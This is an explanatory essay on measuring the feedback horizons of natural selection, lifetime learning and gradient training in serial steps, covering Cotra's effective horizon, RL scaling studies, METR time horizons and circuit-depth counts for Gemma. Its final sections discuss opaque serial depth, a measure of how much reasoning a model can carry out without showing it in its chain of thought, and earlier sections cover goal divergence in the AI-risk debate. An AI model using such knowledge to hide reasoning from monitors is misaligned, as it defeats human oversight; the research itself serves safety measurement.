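# Measuring the feedback horizons of evolution, lifetime learning and gradient training in serial computation

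## The question and the background it needs

A species under natural selection, a brain over a lifetime and a neural network in training all change in response to feedback, but at very different intervals. A reward can alter a brain within moments, while selection on human genes takes as long as people need to grow up and have children. This delay is, loosely, the feedback horizon. It matters to researchers who study whether an artificial intelligence will end up with the goals its developers intended, because a learner that runs for longer between corrections may stray further from those goals. These researchers usually measure the horizon in months or years, but it could also be measured in serial steps, which are operations that cannot start until the previous one has finished.

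The idea of counting that way comes up in the comments on a post of 16 September 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. The post, *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"* (Noosphere89, 2024), responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities) would kill everyone. In one entry, Yudkowsky predicts that a fast gain in ability will break whatever had kept a system in line with its developers' wishes. Noosphere89 replies that developers have a crucial advantage over evolution because their goals are "much more densely defined", whereas evolution had only very sparse reward.

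One commenter doubted that the difference was so large. Evolution's criterion is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves behind, through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. The commenter simplified this to the number of grandchildren, which takes one to three reproductive cycles, or about fifty years, to show. For AI, the commenter argued that a developer would probably be content to secure the right behaviour over the next year, or perhaps only the next month, and that the design cycle for a new system lasts months because the biggest training runs do. The commenter therefore compared five months with fifty years, a factor of 120, or about two orders of magnitude.

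The commenter then questioned the unit, because AIs read, write and think much faster than people. In those five months, an AI might do more serial thinking and serial learning than a person does in fifty years. The commenter was guessing, without having done the arithmetic, and did not know what to make of the computation an AI does in parallel. The commenter ended by wishing that somebody would model the difference carefully and then measure it.

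The reply gave a far longer horizon for evolution. Its argument was that departures from fitness such as birth control took roughly 10,000 to 300,000 years to come about, and that a noticeable new trait normally takes thousands of years, except in bacteria or under extreme selection pressure. Its estimate of the gap was four to five orders of magnitude or more. If the AI's horizon is still taken to be five months, the ratio is between 24,000 and 720,000.

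These figures for evolution are compatible because they measure different things. One person's reproductive success takes about fifty years to become visible, and many rounds of that signal take ten thousand years to add up to a changed species. Converting years into serial steps would leave the same ambiguity.

### Selection, lifetime learning and gradient training

Natural selection needs copying, variation and differences in success. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on slow and fast forms of optimization, uses companies to show why copying matters. Companies vary, and some go bankrupt while others thrive, but a company cannot clone itself as a bacterium can, so the best-run firms of fifty years ago have not filled the world with their descendants. Organisms meet all three conditions. If a mutation alters a gene and its carriers leave more surviving offspring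 on average, the variant becomes slightly more common in the next generation, and over many generations it may spread to nearly the whole population. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett call this process an algorithm because it works in any medium that meets the conditions, according to *the selfish machine*, an essay on whether selection could make AIs selfish. However, selection cannot pass on experience. As Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, what each generation of a non-human species learns is lost when it dies, and only changes in the genes carry over.

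Learning within a lifetime works on the brain that those genes build. The genes supply learning rules and some innate rewards and punishments, such as sweetness and pain, and experience then adjusts the connections between neurons. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* reviews work from the 1990s that links part of this process to a known algorithm, temporal-difference (TD) learning. A TD learner continually predicts future reward. At each moment it compares its old prediction with the reward that has just arrived plus its new prediction, and it corrects the old one by a fraction of the difference. On the standard account, short bursts of the chemical dopamine carry that difference. An animal that hears a tone before every sip of juice soon learns to respond to the tone, much faster than selection could produce the same response.

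A neural network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and gradient training is a way of adjusting them. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, writes a single step as

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + ηₙ P ∇L(θₙ)

Here θₙ stands for all the parameters after n steps, and L(θ) is a score of how well the network does. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. The learning rate ηₙ sets how far to move, and the matrix P adjusts the move differently for different parameters. (Engineers more often subtract the gradient of a loss, a score they want to lower, hence "gradient descent".) Each step starts from the parameters produced by the previous step, so the steps cannot all run at once.

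Large language models go through two main kinds of gradient training. In pretraining, the network reads text and predicts each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The text contains the right answer, and the score rises with the probability the network gave it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network acts. It might play a game or work on a mathematics problem by writing a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons one token after another, and then an answer. One complete attempt is called an episode. A person or a program scores the episode, usually at its end, and the next update makes the choices in high-scoring episodes more likely. The model's parameters do not change while it is writing.

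### Outer and inner processes

The outer process is the slower optimizer, which changes a learner through feedback. The inner process is the learning or reasoning that the learner does between two pieces of that feedback. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* uses the example of an AI that plays Pac-Man. Its inner algorithm takes in the pixels and chooses moves, while the outer algorithm, probably gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it plays better. In the comparison with humans, which the essay goes on to attack, the inner algorithm is the brain's and the outer one is natural selection.

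"Inner" and "outer" are relative labels. Grimmer uses "inner loop" for the updates within one training run and "outer loop" for changes made between runs to the network's starting parameters or its learning rule. Gradient descent is the outer loop relative to the Pac-Man player, but the inner loop relative to whatever redesigns the training.

Outer feedback is often reliable and short on detail. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* asks the reader to picture a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. After years of trading and billions of decisions the owners receive one bit, and they cannot tell whether the accountant, the research budget or a war abroad sank the firm. Grimmer's model of childhood has a similar shape. Suppose that every failure at a task brings some chance of death, and let L(θₙ) now be the logarithm of a child's chance of surviving stage n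 of its learning. The logarithm of its chance of reaching adulthood is then the sum over all the stages,

log F = Σ L(θₙ)

and selection acts on the sum. A child who learned early to avoid snakes and late to avoid deep water can have the same F as one who learned them the other way round.

Selection and gradient training also share some mathematics. Grimmer derives that a Darwinian lineage climbs the log-fitness landscape as noisy gradient ascent would. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. This is a good reason to compare the two as optimizers, but it concerns the direction of each outer step. The commenter's guess was about how much an organism or a model thinks and learns between outer steps.

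### Human goals as the standard example

Arguments about AI cite evolution mainly because of what humans turned out to want. Yudkowsky's list includes the observation that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness, although selection shaped their ancestors around it. They eat because they are hungry and have sex because they enjoy it, and many used contraception when it became available. According to a contributor to *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, the example was originally meant to show only that selecting hard for success at something need not produce a creature that wants that thing. *humans aren't fitness maximizers* sharpens the example by asking whether you would agree to die now if something made of your atoms would then spread your genes as effectively as those atoms allow. How far humans have departed from fitness is disputed, and one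 side in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* counts the number of people alive as a success for evolution.

Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to run into the same problem. He argues that a false belief produces wrong predictions, and the errors push the belief back towards the truth. But a goal that fits the score on every training case gets no such correction, even if it would differ from the intended goal elsewhere. Noosphere89 answers that data can provide the correction, because human books and conversation are full of information about values and developers choose what a model reads, whereas evolution could never control what a child learns from. Noosphere89 also rejects Yudkowsky's description of fitness as an exact and simple target.

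Earlier in the comments, the same skeptical commenter had distinguished two gaps that this argument tends to conflate. The first is between what a learner values and what would maximize its reward in training. For a person, this is the gap between their values and the life that would bring the most reward, with later rewards counting for less. The second is between what a learner values and what its designer intended. For people, the commenter treated inclusive fitness as the designer's goal. An AI could show either gap. It might value something other than its training score, or it might value exactly that score when its developers wanted an honest assistant.

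According to the reply, the gap between an AI's values and its creators' values would probably be much smaller than the gap between human values and evolutionary fitness. The gap between an AI's values and its training reward would probably not be very large either, because developers can use data to build reward functions that capture a great deal of what humans value. The reply included no measurements to support either expectation. Evolution also complicates the comparison because it has no intentions. For humans, "what the designer aimed at" can only mean what selection favoured, whereas for an AI, the designers' aim and the behaviour that training rewards can differ from the start.

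### Which system corresponds to which

The commenter's figure of five months assumes that evolution corresponds to the whole field of machine-learning research, and that learning within a lifetime, including the role of dopamine, corresponds to the training loop with its reward function. A training run is then one lifetime. Research, the outer process, gets its feedback every few months, when developers examine a finished model and decide how to build the next.

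*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* makes much the same pairing from an engineering perspective. It matches the genome with the code for training and running an agent, lifetime learning with the training, an adult's thought with the trained agent, and evolution with the engineers. The essay argues that automated search suits algorithms that are extremely complicated but take little compute to run, such as image classifiers. It argues that people will keep designing learning algorithms by hand, because these take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles.

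Language models challenge that argument because a trained model can learn a new skill from a few examples in its input, without changing its parameters. Buckman treats this in-context learning as the real learning and gradient descent as the evolution that made it possible. On this view, each parameter update resembles a generation, and the AI's horizon shrinks from months to the time between two updates.

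| Source | Counterpart of natural selection | Counterpart of learning in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The commenter in the 2024 exchange | The field of machine-learning research | The training loop |
| *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* | Engineers writing the code | Training the agent |
| Grimmer | Changes between training runs | Parameter updates within a run |
| Buckman | Gradient descent | In-context learning |

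Some resemblances cut across these pairings. In the discussion of *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one participant remarks that evolution more or less follows gradients while brains may not use them at all, which favours Buckman's view. But brains do something like TD learning, and the participant thinks "serial depth" is also weak evidence for matching deep learning with brains. The reply to Noosphere89's doubter quotes a more radical objection, that a single training run is a different kind of thing from evolution. On this view, evolution adjusts a person's innate reward circuitry, and the person then learns from whatever happens in their life. Evolution has no chance to relabel that person's mistakes or supply better data, whereas developers can do both for a model.

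Each pairing picks out a real similarity, so no experiment will show which is correct. We can still choose a pairing, name its outer process and count what happens between two of its feedback events. Grimmer has tried a different common scale, the number of words. At 20,000 words a day, an unbroken line of parents and children would have taken in about 730 billion words over 100,000 years, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. The totals are strikingly close, but the first combines the experience of thousands of generations without separating out how much occurred between one round of selection and the next.

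Can we measure the feedback horizons of selection, lifetime learning and gradient training on one scale, the number of serial steps between pieces of feedback? If so, does a system's place on that scale predict its goal divergence, the gap between what it pursues and what its feedback selected for, as measured by some stated test? The only answer to the second question in the 2024 exchange is the commenter's hunch that the difference "probably matters".

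## What "feedback horizon" can mean

In the 2024 exchange, the commenter's fifty years and the reply's ten thousand years could both seem like plausible horizons for evolution because neither side had defined "horizon". Machine-learning researchers use the word for at least four quantities. The delay is the time between an action and the feedback on it. The feedback interval is the gap between successive feedback events, when the learner receives a signal and can change. The effective horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the learner helped or hurt. The discount horizon is how far into the future rewards still have much weight in the learner's objective. The commenter's figure was a delay, and the reply's is closer to an effective horizon.

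Tasks differ enormously on such measures. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a study from the research group Epoch, contrasts balancing a pole on one hand, where feedback comes in under a second, with running a company, where it can take months or years. The study puts the difference at up to eight orders of magnitude. But the four quantities can also differ by orders of magnitude for one learner on one task. Imagine a company director who reads a sales report every day and plans to sell the company in five years. A new manager takes about a year to affect profits, and managers vary so much that the director needs many appointments to find out whether one way of choosing them beats another. With rough figures, chosen only for illustration, the two tasks look like this:

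| Quantity | Balancing a pole | Running a company |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Half a second until a bad push tips the pole | A year until a new manager affects profits |
| Feedback interval | A tenth of a second between corrections | A day between sales reports |
| Effective horizon | A minute of practice to compare two techniques | Twenty years to compare two ways of choosing managers |
| Discount horizon | Two seconds | Five years |

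The director's effective horizon is about 7,000 times the feedback interval. Even for the pole, the ratio is 600.

### Cotra's effective horizon length

The phrase "effective horizon length" comes from a forecast of when AI might transform the economy, which Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. Cotra used the computing power of the human brain as a guide to the size of model required, then estimated how much computation it would take to train one. That estimate depended heavily on how much experience goes into each useful piece of feedback.

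*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, quotes Cotra's definition of effective horizon length as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given level of confidence whether a perturbation has improved or worsened its performance. According to Cotra, the horizon is longer when the true score arrives rarely and the substitutes for it are noisy or biased, when an action's consequences take a long time to play out or depend on chance, and when some situations are very rare but very important.

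Cotra measured this quantity in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in a second, which for a language model means three or four words. Cotra considered values from one subjective second to a billion, or about 32 years. The estimate of the total computation for training was then

total = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the number of arithmetic operations per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants, and K × P^α gives the number of samples the model needs. If H is ten times as long, training costs ten times as much. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the forecast, Cotra warned that many of the inputs were still poorly pinned down.

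One reader found the units confusing. "How much data" suggests a unit of information, yet Cotra gives H in subjective seconds, and the formula needs subjective seconds per sample. One could perhaps convert data into seconds by asking how long a brain would take to process it, but the reader considered that a leap of faith. The reader also asked why a formula that seems to need the length of a sample should rest on a definition about detecting small changes. Subjective seconds are also hard to convert to a serial scale, because a subjective second fixes how much data a model takes in, but the number of serial operations the model performs on those data depends on how it is built.

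In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) asked Cotra how the effective horizon relates to noise in the gradient. Cotra thought the two were related but distinct. An image classifier that finds out whether it was right on only one image in a hundred will need many more images, but it can process them all in parallel because no guess depends on another. Making a pot of coffee has less noise but a longer horizon, because the result is clear but comes only after the learner has walked to the kitchen, put the pot on, waited and poured.

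In the interview, the horizon meant how long a model acts in series before it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. That could be one word for a language model, ten minutes for a game of StarCraft or years for an animal whose success depends on reproducing. The 2020 definition is broader because noise also lengthens the horizon. The interview definition suits a serial scale better because it excludes anything a learner can handle by processing more examples in parallel.

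### Discount horizons

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms count a reward for less the later it comes. If the discount rate is γ, a number between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γ^t. The weights add up to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and researchers often use this sum as the horizon. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. This is no sharp cut-off. A reward 100 steps away still has about 37% of its full weight, and one 500 steps away has less than 1%.

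Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, used another conversion. They defined a horizon h by

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), or equivalently h = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)

This method replaces the fading weights with a window of h equally weighted steps that has the same centre. The average position of the weights is γ/(1 − γ) steps ahead, and the middle of a window from step 0 to step h − 1 is (h − 1)/2. For γ = 0.99, the average position is 99 steps ahead, which is the middle of a window from step 0 to step 198, so h = 199. The same γ therefore gives a horizon of 100 or 199 steps, depending on the formula.

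According to Cotra, the discount rates that researchers used for Atari games in 2015 implied that a model was trained to maximize reward over roughly the next seven seconds. By 2020, the rates for the strategy games Dota 2 and StarCraft implied five to ten minutes. But engineers choose γ, and their choice does not determine when feedback arrives or how often the learner changes. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents with γ = 0.999, which gives a discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of 1,000 steps. Yet the agents played only 16 steps in each copy of the game between rounds of updating, about one-sixtieth of that horizon. The algorithm could update them this early because they also learned to predict future reward, and it used their predictions in place of the rewards after the sixteenth step.

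### How far ahead a learner has to search

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) use "effective horizon" in a different sense from Cotra's 2020 forecast. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning works at all. If a game offers A actions at each of T steps, there are A^T possible sequences, and in the worst case a learner has to try nearly all of them to find the only one that earns a reward. Real algorithms often succeed with far fewer attempts.

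Their measure comes from a simple algorithm that builds up a policy one step at a time. To choose an action, it tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. After each sequence it plays on at random to the end of the episode, repeats this m times and averages the scores. It then keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. In total this takes T² × A^k × m steps of play, which is the same as T² × A^H if

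H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest H at which the algorithm has at least an even chance of finding the best policy. This H is an exponent, so adding 1 to it multiplies the compute needed for training by A, whereas doubling Cotra's H only doubles the compute.

In the first of three toy tasks, only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, and H is about as long as the whole episode. In the second, every correct action earns an immediate reward, and H is small and hardly depends on the episode's length. The third task shows that a long delay does not by itself make a task hard to learn. The learner earns the same rewards as in the second task but receives them all at the end, so the delay is as long as the episode. H stays the same because a good first action still raises the average score of the random continuations.

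Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 environments from Atari games, the Procgen collection of video games and simple grid worlds. For each, they listed every possible state and calculated H or an upper limit on it. They then ran PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which found the best policy in 95 of the environments within five million steps. In those 95, the measure's predictions of how many steps PPO would need had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual number, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of play, but H is at most 10.2 and PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

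This is good evidence that the delay and the length of an episode predict difficulty poorly. But the calculation requires a complete table of states and outcomes, which nobody has for a brain or for a language model working on open-ended tasks. It also assumes an environment without chance events, and it doesn't account for a learner's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

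### The MNIST experiment of 2023

Hilton and colleagues had a broader aim than measuring horizons. Language models improve smoothly as they grow and train for longer, and the three researchers, then at OpenAI, wanted to know whether reinforcement learning follows similar laws. Scores in games do not rise smoothly, so they replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least computation with which any model in a family reaches that score. In three Procgen games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and a toy task, intrinsic performance I roughly followed

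I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

Here N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The law implies that the best model size grows as a power of the computation budget. The exponent was between roughly 0.4 and 0.8, a range that includes earlier estimates for language models. The amount of training differed far more between tasks, with a model of a given size needing about 2,000 times as much on Dota 2 as on the toy task.

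They suspected that a longer horizon was part of the reason, and the toy task let them change the horizon while keeping everything else the same. The task used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At each step the agent saw a random digit, unrelated to the last, named it and immediately received 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. They then varied γ, so that the algorithm gave each answer credit for the rewards of later answers, even though the earlier answer could not have influenced them.

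The effect on learning follows from a short calculation. A policy-gradient algorithm makes an action more likely in proportion to its estimated advantage, which in this experiment was

r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + … − V

where r_t is the immediate reward and V is the agent's prediction of the whole sum. Only r_t depends on the current answer. The prediction soon absorbs the average of the later rewards, and what remains of them is a random error ε with an average of zero. Because the rewards are independent, their variances add:

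Var(ε) = (γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) Var(r) = γ²/(1 − γ²) × Var(r)

The definition of h gives γ = (h − 1)/(h + 1). Substituting this turns the fraction into (h − 1)²/4h, so that

Var(ε) = ¼ (h + 1/h − 2) Var(r)

The error is independent of the current digit and answer, so its contribution simply adds to the variation that the gradient has anyway. The covariance matrix of the gradient, which records how much its components vary and how they vary together, is therefore approximately

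Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the variation that remains when the agent counts only the immediate reward. Π combines the factor ¼ Var(r) with the sensitivity of the gradient to the error. Neither depends on h. The bracket is zero at h = 1 and about 197 at h = 199. The 1/h term soon becomes negligible, so the variance grows roughly linearly with h, starting above zero.

If a gradient has c times the variance, a learner can compensate by averaging over c times as many samples. The number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore also be linear in h, a + bh. To check this, Hilton and colleagues trained networks of different sizes at ten values of h from 1 to 256, each on about 34 million digits, and recorded how many digits each network needed to reach 99% accuracy in training. The results lay close to straight lines, though less so for short horizons and large networks. At the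 shortest horizons, the number of digits fell as h rose, probably because of a poorly chosen training setting.

The intercept a refines Cotra's assumption that data requirements are proportional to the horizon, by adding an amount of data that is needed however short the horizon is. Doubling the horizon nearly doubles the data requirement only when bh is much larger than a, and the researchers did not know whether any realistic task reaches that point.

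The derivation also assumes that timesteps are independent. In most tasks, an action changes what happens next, so later rewards carry information about it as well as noise. Rewards in the toy task were never delayed, so the experiment measured how much looking ahead hurts training when it has no benefit. The agent also had no need to explore, since it immediately received a reward or no reward for each digit. Hilton and colleagues speculated that in other tasks the horizon depends on how delayed the rewards are for whatever the agent is currently learning, and that γ sets only an upper limit.

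### What work from 2026 adds

When an agent has to explore, the number of attempts it needs can grow exponentially rather than linearly with the length of the task. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes an artificial task in which an agent succeeds only if it carries out one exact sequence of L actions, with no feedback on the way. If there are A actions to choose from at each step, a random attempt succeeds with probability A^(−L), so the agent needs A^L attempts on average. With four actions and a sequence of ten, that is about a million. If a landmark divides the sequence into two segments of five that the agent can solve separately, each segment takes about 1,000 attempts. The final reward comes after the same number of steps in both versions, so neither the delay nor the length of the episode distinguishes them.

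Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well scaling laws for reinforcement learning predict larger runs, which earlier work had mostly not checked. They fitted laws to small runs on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, and predicted the best model size for a run with ten times the computation. The prediction was 31% too high for Starpilot and 3% too high for Craftax. With a hundred times the computation, the Craftax agent scored 54.0%; the previous best published result was 20.6%.

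Despite the smooth overall trend in Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵. The agents first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon, which brought more reward, and largely stopped fighting. The researchers suggest that swapping one skill for another required no extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from seeing more of the game for the same computation. They doubt that one scaling law can cover every environment. They kept γ at 0.999 throughout, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the straight line from the MNIST experiment.

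### The horizon length hypothesis as a forecasting tool

Cotra's formula includes what others have called the horizon length hypothesis. This is the claim that the computation needed to learn a task depends on the task's horizon length and on a power of the model's size, with the same exponent for all tasks. If it were true and horizons were easy to measure, forecasters could estimate, before anyone tried, how much computation it would take to train an AI to run a company.

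*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concluded that they cannot. Its author thought it more likely than not that the number of feedback loops should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, but the multiplying factor for the horizon was hard to find. One way to find it is to train models of many sizes on the task and fit a curve. This takes a great deal of computation and careful tuning, and even OpenAI's researchers had made mistakes in such experiments. The other way is to reason about how long the task's feedback loops are. This probably gives too high a figure, because people learn much of how to run a company from feedback that arrives well within months, and nobody knows how to divide the task into its shorter parts.

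Training methods also complicate the definition. A developer can do most of the training on short-horizon tasks that take little compute and then move to a few long ones, or can start with easy versions of a task and gradually make them harder. The study proposes treating each phase of training separately, since predicting the next word has a much shorter horizon than learning from people's ratings of whole answers, but the author had not tested this. Under this proposal, a single language model would have several horizons on any serial scale, one for each phase.

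### METR's time horizon

The horizon that people now quote most often in discussions of AI is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes human professionals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI testing organisation METR, estimates this by testing a model on tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its success rate. The horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3, and for the best models it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

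One of the paper's main authors later explained on METR's website that the figure is the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not the length of time it can work independently. The AI usually finishes much faster than a human would. A model's horizon also varies enormously with the kind of task. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A model's training history is the same in every test, so its time horizon does not measure how often it received feedback in training.

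*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) relays a simple explanation of why time horizons grow so fast. Suppose a task has n independent steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n, which equals one half when n is about 0.69/ε. An error rate of 1% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. This explanation involves only reliability, not the feedback interval.

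Human working time is also a poor guide to how many steps an AI takes. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) points out that a simple job, such as going through a long list, can require many calls to a program, while a hard question may need only one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can also turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. One run in that study took 98 actions and 22 minutes but changed only two things in the outside world.

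Still, people understandably connect METR's measure with Cotra's. The AI Futures Project suggests that AIs struggle with long tasks because most of their training consists of short ones, which take few resources and are easy to grade. This hypothesis links the two horizons, but the post acknowledges that Cotra's definition differs from its own. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, treats them as one quantity. It argues that Cotra's estimate based on a horizon of seconds is ruled out because AIs can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But that estimate concerned the feedback a model needs in training, and a model that received feedback on every word might still be able to do a job that takes a person a week.

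All these studies measure either the resources needed for learning or the difficulty of the tasks a finished model can do. In the MNIST experiment, the target was the correct digit whether h was 1 or 256, and only the number of digits the agents had to see changed. The Craftax agents did stop fighting, but the study examined this change in behaviour as a reason why model size and performance are hard to predict. None of the studies tested whether a longer horizon, in any sense of the word, leads a learner to adopt different goals.

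## What counts as a serial step in a brain and in a network

Neither Cotra's subjective seconds nor METR's time horizon counts the operations that a system has to perform one after another.

One person adding eight numbers makes seven additions in a row, because each one after the first needs the previous total. Four people can finish in three rounds. Each person adds one pair of numbers, then two of them add the four results in pairs, and one adds the last two. They still make seven additions, but the longest chain in which each addition depends on the one before has shrunk from seven to three. The length of that chain is the serial part of the work, and additions done at the same time are parallel. With enough people, adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, so a million numbers take 20.

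Theorists widely believe that no reasonable number of processors working in parallel could solve some problems in a few rounds, even though a single computer can solve them in a reasonable number of steps. One example is planning a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

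Calendar time depends on the speed of the hardware as well as the length of the chain. The same model performs the same operations in half the time on chips that are twice as fast. The difference in speed between a brain and a computer is far greater, since neurons work in milliseconds and computer components in nanoseconds. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, mention that StarCraft tournaments let programs play against people only if the programs slow down to a rate of action that people can sustain.

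### Three candidate measures

Three quantities could replace calendar time as a measure of the feedback horizon:

- Reasoning steps per feedback event are the serial steps of thought between two feedback events, with the learner's parameters unchanged.
- Inner updates per feedback event are the changes that the inner process makes to its own parameters between two feedback events of the outer process. In a brain, the parameters are mainly the strengths of the connections between neurons.
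- Information per feedback event is the most bits that one feedback event can tell the outer process about what to change. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a mark from 0 to 15 carries at most four bits.

A system can score high on one of these and low on another, as three invented cases illustrate:

| Learner | Reasoning steps | Inner updates | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes a proof of 10,000 tokens, and a checker marks it right or wrong | 10,000 tokens | 0 | At most 1 bit |
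| A language model predicts one token of a text, and training then supplies the right one | 1 run of the network | 0 | At most 18 bits, if there are 262,144 possible tokens |
| A program looks up moves in a table and corrects the table after each of a million moves, and its designer then keeps or scraps it | 1 look-up between corrections | 1,000,000 | At most 1 bit |

Both the proof writer and the game player receive a single bit of feedback at the end, but the proof writer computes for a long time without changing, while the game player computes very little and changes a million times.

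Whether a change counts as thinking or updating depends on what counts as a parameter. In-context learning leaves the parameters alone, so under these definitions it adds to a model's reasoning steps. Test-time training lets some experimental models adjust their own parameters while they work on a task. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, counts such changes as part of the model's own computation and assigns training that a company carries out between runs to an outer process. By the same rule, an ordinary language model makes no inner updates, unlike a model with test-time training.

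### Layers, passes and tokens

A network computes in layers, each working on the output of the layer before. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. In an ordinary language model, a forward pass produces one token, which then becomes part of the input to the next pass. Google's small open model Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. Writing a 1,000-token chain of thought takes it 1,000 forward passes, or 26,000 layers in sequence. Reading a question adds very little to this count, because the model processes all the words in parallel.

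In some designs, the number of tokens is a poor guide to the number of passes. A looped model repeats its layers several times before it writes anything, and a latent-reasoning model feeds its internal numbers back into its first layer without turning them into words, so counting tokens would miss most of their serial computation. Counting tokens would overstate the serial computation of Google's DiffusionGemma, which starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them together (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*). It usually takes 12 to 16 passes, and at most 48, to write a block of 256 tokens, while an ordinary model would need 256.

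Layers are a loose unit as well, since designers disagree about what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore break a network down into a circuit of simple operations, or gates. A gate can combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function within a size limit. The limit rules out circuits that replace the computation with a huge table of stored answers. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function within the size limit gives an upper bound on the network's depth.

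Their smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each and one output:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero. That takes two steps.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights in parallel (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). That takes four.
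- The output unit multiplies four numbers and adds the products, which takes three.

The total is 9, although the network has only three layers of weights.

Opaque serial depth is the longest run of serial steps without an intermediate result that a person could read, such as a written token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues devised it to estimate how much reasoning a model can do without revealing it in its chain of thought, but it can also be used to count serial computation. In an ordinary language model, the longest such run is one forward pass, and multiplying its depth by the number of tokens gives roughly the number of serial steps in a whole chain of thought.

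### Two counts for one model

For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand a depth of at most

4,370 + 8 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens the model is looking at. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. In 22 of the 26 layers, the model combines information from at most 512 neighbouring tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. The other four layers take in the whole text, which at the maximum of 32,768 tokens means 181 steps each. Turning tokens into numbers and back takes another 48, for a total of 4,490. The researchers also wrote a program to do the calculation automatically, and it gives 5,728 for the same model because it misses some shortcuts, such as including a constant in a sum instead of adding it separately.

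Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and their circuits can have at most 10²⁶ gates. Gemma works with 16-bit numbers, so two of them fit into one value and the first round of a sum can combine four numbers instead of two. Several simple operations in a row can also merge into one gate. Under these rules a layer takes 73 steps, or 79 if it takes in the whole text, and producing a token takes another 32. For standard models in general they give the approximation

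depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values that represent each token, S is the length of the text and the brackets mean rounding up. With Gemma's 26 layers, 1,152 values and 32,768 tokens, this comes to 1,976.

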